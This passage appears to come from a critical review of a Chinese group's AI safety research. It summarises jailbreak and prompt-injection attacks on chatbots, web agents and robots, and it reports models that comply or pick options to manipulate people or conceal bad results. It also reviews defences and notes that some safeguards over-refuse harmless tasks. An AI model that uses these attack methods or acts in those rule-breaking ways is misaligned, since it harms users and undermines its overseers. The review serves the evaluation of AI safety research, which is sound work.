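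Judges make mistakes too. Suppose a judge recognises 90 percent of real successes and wrongly counts 10 percent of failures as successes. If the true success rate is 5 percent, the measured rate will be 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 95, or 14 percent. A judge's errors can also differ between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50 percent and the judge is 80 percent accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46 and 60 percent.

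The judge in the bi-modal study had another weakness, because ChatGPT both reworded the requests and decided whether they had worked. An attack that is repeated until its judge marks it a success will tend to find that judge's mistakes. Three human volunteers also checked the answers, which is a useful safeguard.

Small samples add further uncertainty. RACE's 82 percent success rate on o1 is 41 successes out of 50, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 69 to 90 percent. The interval for DeepSeek R1's 92 percent is about 81 to 97 percent, so the test can't establish that o1 is safer.

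The wording of the task also affects whether an attack succeeds. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) kept the attacker and its method fixed over 22,500 attacks and changed only the instructions. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model typically did (1.31).

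Despite these caveats, the attacks do appear to work. GPT-4o complied with none of the 50 AdvBench requests when asked directly, but with 47 under RACE. Sampling error can't explain a difference that large, and a bad judge probably can't either. The rankings of attacks and of models are much less certain.

A successful jailbreak also may not give a criminal a useful answer, because jailbreaks can make a model worse at its task. This degradation offers less protection with stronger models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, mostly with biology questions. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 percent of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost only 7.7 percent.

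### How do newer models hold up?

The models in both papers are now old, but the bi-modal attack still works on some of their successors. *PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026) tested a slightly adapted version, built on open models, by sending 1,100 of the resulting inputs to each of several newer models. The attack succeeded 7.9 percent of the time on Claude Opus 4.6, 15.9 on GPT-5.4, 38.4 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 49.1 on GPT-5.5.

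Newer versions weren't reliably safer. GPT-5.5 did much worse than GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.7 (43.6 percent) did much worse than Opus 4.6. Gallivanone and colleagues used one automated judge and treat the rates as relative, not absolute. They note that recent models seldom comply outright and that the harmful material usually appears inside a longer, more cautious answer. Their results table has no row for plain requests, so it is unclear how much the attack contributed to each rate.

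The bi-modal attack is no longer among the strongest. Attacks that write the harmful request as text in the image did better on most models. The best of them succeeded 77.8 percent of the time on Claude Opus 4.6, where the bi-modal attack mostly failed.

The evidence on how well RACE works against newer models is indirect. Under MT-JailBench's strictest conditions, Crescendo's success rate was 67.3 percent on GPT-4o but only 18.3 percent on GPT-5, so multi-turn attacks from RACE's generation may be much less effective on newer models. *ADVERSA* (2026) describes a very small test of a different multi-turn attack, with five conversations per model. The attack succeeded twice on Claude Opus 4.6 and once each on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three of those four successes came in the first round, so they didn't require a long conversation.

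### Should researchers publish attack code?

Ying and colleagues released the code for both attacks. In the bi-modal paper they defend "full disclosure" as a way to encourage security research and better defences. In the RACE paper they acknowledge that the work has dual uses, oppose malicious ones, and say they left out explicitly harmful outputs. They leave comprehensive defences to future work. Neither ethics statement mentions warning the affected companies before publication.

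The best argument for their policy is that attack results are hard to trust until someone else repeats them, as the disagreement over Chain of Attack shows. Code also helps groups that can't afford to build attacks from scratch. Gallivanone and colleagues give this as their reason for releasing 47,524 ready-made attacks, of which 13,070 use the bi-modal method.

The objection that anyone can run the code is most serious for open models, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, whereas a company can update the chatbot it hosts. PHANTOM also found that attacks built on open models often work on closed ones, so even white-box code can threaten a commercial service.

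Researchers can choose something between full release and secrecy. Those who reran the bi-modal attack plan to give their own code only to people they have verified. Feffer and colleagues keep their raw attacks and answers from the public but offer them to researchers and affected developers on request. They also promise that, before any release, they will notify the developers of the open models they targeted. Either arrangement would allow independent checks, but it would slow them down, and someone would have to decide who counts as a researcher.

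The case for immediate release seems weaker for RACE than for the bi-modal attack. RACE works through an ordinary chat interface, and the best defence in the paper still let through about half of the HarmBench requests. Delaying release and warning the companies would have done little harm to science.

### Later jailbreak papers

Like VEIL, which targeted video generators, the later papers move beyond text and single images. In *DMN*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) spread a request over several images and report success rates above 90 percent on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Zonghao Ying and three of the Qihoo 360 researchers who worked on RACE are co-authors, but neither Liu is. Both Lius worked on *Uncovering Strategic Egoism Behaviors in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests whether nine commercial models will break rules for their own short-term gain. The models that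 did so more often were also easier to jailbreak.

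## What tests and defences has the group built, and where does it stand in Chinese research?

The group's safety tests show that many models do harmful things when asked directly, without a jailbreak. Its defences stop most of the attacks and hazards in their own tests while making the models modestly less useful, but there is little evidence on how well they work against an attacker who adapts to them. Within Chinese research, the group concentrates on attacks and tests and does less to repair the models it finds unsafe.

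### Testing chatbots

A chatbot safety test needs a set of harmful requests and a way to mark the answers. In *SafeBench*, Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) automated both for vision-language models. They asked ten language models which kinds of answer would do the most harm, and sorted the replies into 23 types of risk. The models then wrote 1,000 requests for each type. GPT-4o scored each request on how feasible, how harmful and how well suited to a vision-language model it was. The researchers kept the best 100 of each type, 2,300 in all.

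Every request comes with a picture. One model describes a suitable scene, an image generator draws it, and another model describes the result. If the two descriptions don't match, the generator draws a new picture. This seems worth the effort, because these pictures led to more harmful answers than blank, noisy or unrelated ones.

SafeBench uses a jury of five small open models to mark the answers. Each juror has a persona, such as a wise elder, and votes on whether the answer is harmful. The jurors then read each other's reasons, may change their votes, and decide by majority. The jury's agreement with human volunteers was 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Discussion raised the average juror's agreement with the final verdict from 0.37 to 0.61, but this proves little by itself, since jurors who just follow the majority would also agree more.

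The six commercial models gave harmful answers to between 0.7 percent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 3.4 percent (GPT-4o) of the requests. The 15 open models averaged 28 percent and ranged from 1.2 percent for Phi-3-Vision to 55.1 percent for Qwen2-VL-2B. Most of the vision-language models the researchers checked were less safe than the language models inside them, so learning to handle images may weaken earlier safety training.

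A model that answered few plain requests could still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. Qwen-VL-Chat answered 10.4 percent of the plain requests, but 50 to 68 percent under three jailbreaks. The exact increase is uncertain because the jailbreak tests used a smaller sample of requests.

In the paper's tests, Qwen2-Audio, a speech model, gave harmful answers to 12 to 15 percent of spoken requests, and to 58 percent when Ying and colleagues added text. They attribute the increase to the combination of sound and text. That doesn't follow, because the added text told the model to start its answer by agreeing, which is a well-known jailbreak in itself.

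The group tested the safety of DeepSeek's models against Chinese rules. For *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) worked with Qihoo 360 and based 3,100 requests on a national standard for generative AI services. The standard covers discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights and content that violates "core socialist values". This last category includes terrorism and false information, but also inciting subversion of the state. Some content classed as unsafe in the test may be ordinary political speech in other countries.

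| Model | Plain, Chinese | Plain, English | Jailbroken, Chinese | Jailbroken, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.3 | 12.9 | mostly 95–100 | mostly 95–100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 62.2 | mostly 80–90 | mostly 85–95 |

The paper's headline figure is an average gap of 21.7 percentage points between the rates of unsafe answers in English and Chinese, but nearly all of it comes from R1, whose gap is about 40 points. V3's gap is under four points, and on commercial misconduct V3 gave slightly more unsafe answers in Chinese than in English. The results are good evidence that R1's safety training carried over badly to English, but they don't show a general weakness in DeepSeek's models.

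Ying and colleagues attribute R1's higher rates of unsafe answers on plain requests to the reasoning it displays before answering. But they didn't test this by hiding the reasoning, and under jailbreaks V3 did worse than R1. A model can mostly resist these jailbreaks, since Tencent's Hunyuan gave unsafe answers only 1.9 percent of the time.

The researchers also read a sample of the answers themselves. They found that DeepSeek-VL2, a vision-language model that had appeared fairly safe, often replied with meaningless strings of words, which the model judge had counted as safe.

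### Testing agents

Liu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTSAFE*, tested agents that control a robot in a household simulator. They wrote 1,350 hazardous instructions for 45 rooms. A third of the instructions would harm a person, a third would damage the surroundings and a third would damage the robot. They then altered each instruction with each of six known jailbreaks, which gave another 8,100. They separately scored whether the agent recognised the objects, whether it refused or made a plan, and whether the plan worked in the simulator. The table shows the percentage of instructions that each model refused.

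| Model | Harm to a person, plain | Jailbroken | Damage to surroundings, plain | Jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4V | 90.0 | 58.3 | 27.6 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 84.9 | 11.6 | 48.3 |
| Grok 2 | 60.2 | 64.9 | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 46.4 | 61.7 | 3.6 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.2 | 55.4 | 2.4 | 14.8 |

Liu and colleagues write that jailbreaks significantly reduced refusals, but in their tables this is true only of GLM-4V. The other four models refused at least as often as before, and all five produced fewer complete harmful plans. The jailbreaks came from research on chatbots and included ciphers and translations, which may have confused the agents or made them more likely to refuse. More worryingly, most models rarely refused a plain instruction to damage the room.

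The agents carried out only 5 to 22 percent of the instructions to damage their surroundings, while four of the five carried out 64 to 70 percent of the harmless instructions. The simulator doesn't support every action, so the gap may not be due to caution. GLM-4V, which refused the most, carried out only 4.7 percent of the harmless instructions, so it also performed poorly on ordinary tasks.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review that covers AGENTSAFE, criticises tests of this kind for relying mostly on household simulators. The results may not carry over to a factory or a street.

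Strangers can also attack agents that browse the web by planting attacks in pages. In *SecureWebArena*, Ying, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested nine agents on 330 tasks across six simulated websites, for a total of 2,970 runs. They used six kinds of attack. Two come from the user: jailbreaks and malicious additions to an ordinary request. The other four come from the page: pop-ups, fake adverts, confusing layouts and planted instructions.

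Pop-ups achieved the attacker's goal in 77 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the agent, and planted instructions did so in 0 to 47 percent. The average success rate across all six attacks ranged from 46 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 65 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro among the five general-purpose models. Ying and colleagues describe Gemini as comparatively resilient, although attacks on it had the highest average success rate of the five.

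Two models trained specifically to operate screens, UI-TARS-1.5 and Aguvis, had the lowest averages, at 31 and 28 percent. But the study doesn't measure how well an agent does its ordinary task, and an agent that often loses track of its task will also fail to do what an attacker wants.

The study's best feature is that it scores an agent's reasoning, actions and final result separately. Under jailbreaks, GPT-5 initially went along with the attack in 80 percent of runs but completed the harm in 40 percent. Scoring only the reasoning would overstate the damage, and scoring only the result would miss harmful actions that the agent started and then abandoned.

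### Do models make selfish choices?

In *Uncovering Strategic Egoism Behaviors in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models break rules for their own gain. The first version has 160 scenarios from schools, markets, government, companies and healthcare. Each gives the model a role, some rules and an incentive to ignore them. A personnel manager, for example, might lose a pay rise because careful compliance checks slow down the work. The model then chooses among six selfish options, such as manipulating people or concealing bad results, and one that complies with the rules.

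Seven models chose a selfish option 69.1 percent of the time on average. In an enlarged version of the test with 880 scenarios, the average was 67.96 percent.

These numbers don't show that the models are selfish, because six of the seven options are selfish and choosing at random would produce a selfish choice 85.7 percent of the time. The models chose the compliant option 30.9 percent of the time, about twice as often as chance. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash, which chose selfishly 87.5 percent of the time, did no better than chance. If the test offered one selfish option and one compliant one, the same models might choose selfishly far less often.

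The order of the options may also matter. The first two options made up 43 percent of the models' answers and the sixth only 0.4 percent, and the paper doesn't mention shuffling the options.

Even with a balanced set of options, the test would only measure what a model picks for a character in a story, since the model gains nothing from the manager's pay rise. A better test would remove the incentive from some scenarios to see whether the choices change, and let models write their own solutions. Zhang and colleagues plan to add agent settings and human checks. So far, the study supports only the narrower claim that models often pick a rule-breaking action when most of the options break the rules.

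The paper also reports that the more selfish models used more toxic language. This pattern depends on two of the seven models, Gemini and GLM. The other five had similarly low toxicity, whether they made selfish choices 51 or 74 percent of the time.

### RoboSafe checks an agent's actions

*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a safeguard that checks each action before a robot performs it, without changing the robot's own model. It is designed for dangers that fixed rules tend to miss because the action is normally safe, such as turning on a microwave with a fork inside or turning on a stove and not turning it off again.

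At the start of a task, a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the instruction and writes rules about order and timing, such as "turn off the stove within two steps". RoboSafe checks the robot's recent steps against these rules before each action. If the robot is about to break a rule, RoboSafe inserts the missing step and lets the task continue.

RoboSafe also checks whether the action is dangerous in its current setting. Gemini lists the visible objects and their properties, and RoboSafe retrieves the three most similar cases from a memory of past ones. The similarity score weights the action at 60 percent and the context at 40 percent. Gemini uses these cases to write short conditions in Python, such as whether the robot is holding a knife. RoboSafe runs them and blocks the action if any condition detects a danger.

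RoboSafe's final check is code, which makes it exact and lets a person read it. But a model, Gemini, still writes the conditions, so RoboSafe will miss any danger they don't cover.

The researchers compared RoboSafe with other safeguards on three agents running on GPT-4o, using tasks from *SafeAgentBench* (2024), another test of household agents. The other safeguards included AgentSpec, which uses rules people write in advance; GuardAgent, which was designed for software agents; and ThinkSafe, which uses a model to judge whether each action is harmful.

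| Safeguard | Hazardous tasks carried out | Harmless tasks completed | Long tasks planned safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 96.2 | 10.0 |
| AgentSpec | 66.2 | 91.2 | 9.3 |
| GuardAgent | 54.2 | 53.9 | 8.7 |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6 | 24.1 | 6.0 |
| RoboSafe | 4.8 | 89.0 | 36.7 |

These percentages are averages over the three agents. ThinkSafe stopped nearly as many hazardous tasks as RoboSafe, but it also stopped most of the harmless ones. RoboSafe reduced the completion of harmless tasks by about seven percentage points, a loss worth accepting for the hazardous tasks it stopped. On long tasks, where the order of steps matters, RoboSafe did much better than the alternatives but still left nearly two thirds of them without a safe plan.

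RoboSafe's memory started with eight examples based on the same benchmark used to test it, which may have helped it. A different kind of home would be a harder test. The reported running time probably leaves out the time Gemini takes, because it rises from 0.13 to 0.15 seconds with RoboSafe, and 0.02 seconds is too little for Gemini to examine a scene and write code. The test on a physical robot arm consisted of two demonstrations.

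The group's 2026 safeguard for driving models, GuardAD, also checks planned actions against explicit rules.

### Adversarial training against jailbreaks

The group has also contributed to a defence that changes the model itself. In *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025) took adversarial training from image classifiers and applied it to vision-language models. Nanjing University of Science and Technology led the work, and Aishan Liu was a co-author.

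A vision-language model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, and a language model, which writes the answer. Between them is a small component called the projector, which translates the numbers into a form that the language model can use. Lu and colleagues first alter images by up to 8 out of 255 per colour value, using PGD. They then train the projector to make this quantity small:

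‖F(x′) − F(x)‖²

x is the original image, x′ is the altered one and F is the projector's output. When the quantity is close to zero, the language model receives nearly the same information from both images, so the alteration has little effect.

Next, they add text attacks and train the projector and language model together. The model learns to refuse the attacked requests while still answering ordinary ones. Each goal has its own loss, and the goal with the higher recent average loss gets more weight. If the averages are 3 for refusals and 1 for ordinary answers, refusals get three quarters of the weight.

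The average attack success rate across five kinds of jailbreak fell from 45.2 to 5.4 percent on LLaVA, from 26.6 to 0.2 percent on Bunny and from 43.4 to 6.8 percent on mPLUG-Owl2. Accuracy on ordinary questions about images rose by 3.2 points on LLaVA but fell by 0.7 on Bunny and 3.5 on mPLUG-Owl2. These losses are far smaller than the 18 points ResNet-50 lost from adversarial training in RobustART, although the tasks are very different.

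That accuracy score doesn't show whether the trained models wrongly refuse harmless questions on sensitive subjects. The jailbreaks also came from a fixed collection, so none were designed to beat the newly trained models. An attacker who can see a model's weights could design such jailbreaks, and all three models are open. The results are promising against known jailbreaks but provide little evidence about new ones made for the defended model.

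### The group's place in China

The group is well connected to the Chinese state. Its papers acknowledge funding from the National Natural Science Foundation and a national AI programme, and its DeepSeek study turns a government standard into a test. The group says its Chongming testing platform, also called AISafety, is built into an industry ministry testing platform and has been used on systems from 15 leading companies. If so, its tests matter to Chinese companies as well as to other researchers. A public list of the companies, or of the defects they fixed, would make the claim much stronger.

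The group has also tried to shape the field through teaching and competitions, with a 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Security*, and the ATLAS Challenge 2025, a contest in attacking multimodal models. *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (Ying, Wu et al., 2025), the report on the contest, has 48 authors, including Dawn Song and the computer-vision researchers Alan Yuille and Philip Torr. The author list shows that the group can bring well-known foreign researchers into a project, but not how much each of them contributed.

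Tsinghua University's CoAI group takes a different approach to safety testing in *SafetyBench* (2023), which has 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. It mainly tests whether a model recognises what is safe, and a computer can mark the answers without a model judge. The Beihang group's SafeBench tests whether a model will help with something harmful, which is closer to the real danger, but the score depends on a jury of models.

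*Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested V3 and R1 against the same national standard a month before the Beihang study. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) also produced safety-trained versions of R1 and six smaller models derived from it. The Beihang study added English, jailbreaks and image models, but it did not produce safer versions of the models it tested.

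The group's claims to be first need checking. AGENTSAFE claims to be the first comprehensive benchmark of its kind, but SafeAgentBench had made a very similar claim six months earlier. Lu and colleagues call their method the first adversarial training against jailbreaks for vision-language models, but *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) had claimed the same a month before. Several teams were clearly working on the same problems at once, and the group was often among the early ones.

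### What does Qihoo 360 gain?

360 sells security products, so it benefits when people worry about security. Joint papers with a leading university give it publicity and credibility, and may help it recruit students. The DeepSeek study raises a more direct conflict of interest, because 360 also develops language models. The study compares models from DeepSeek, ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba, but none from 360.

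In return, a security company can offer engineers experienced in finding flaws and knowledge of how criminals attack real systems. It might also offer access to commercial products, but the joint papers show little sign of this, since DeepSeek's models are open to anyone and SecureWebArena mostly uses simulated websites.

There is no clear sign that 360 has made the findings more alarming. AGENTSAFE, which had no 360 co-author, overstates the effect of jailbreaks, while SecureWebArena, which had one, rates Gemini too favourably. The DeepSeek team also released its code, so a rival company that doubts the results can rerun the tests and add 360's models to the comparison.
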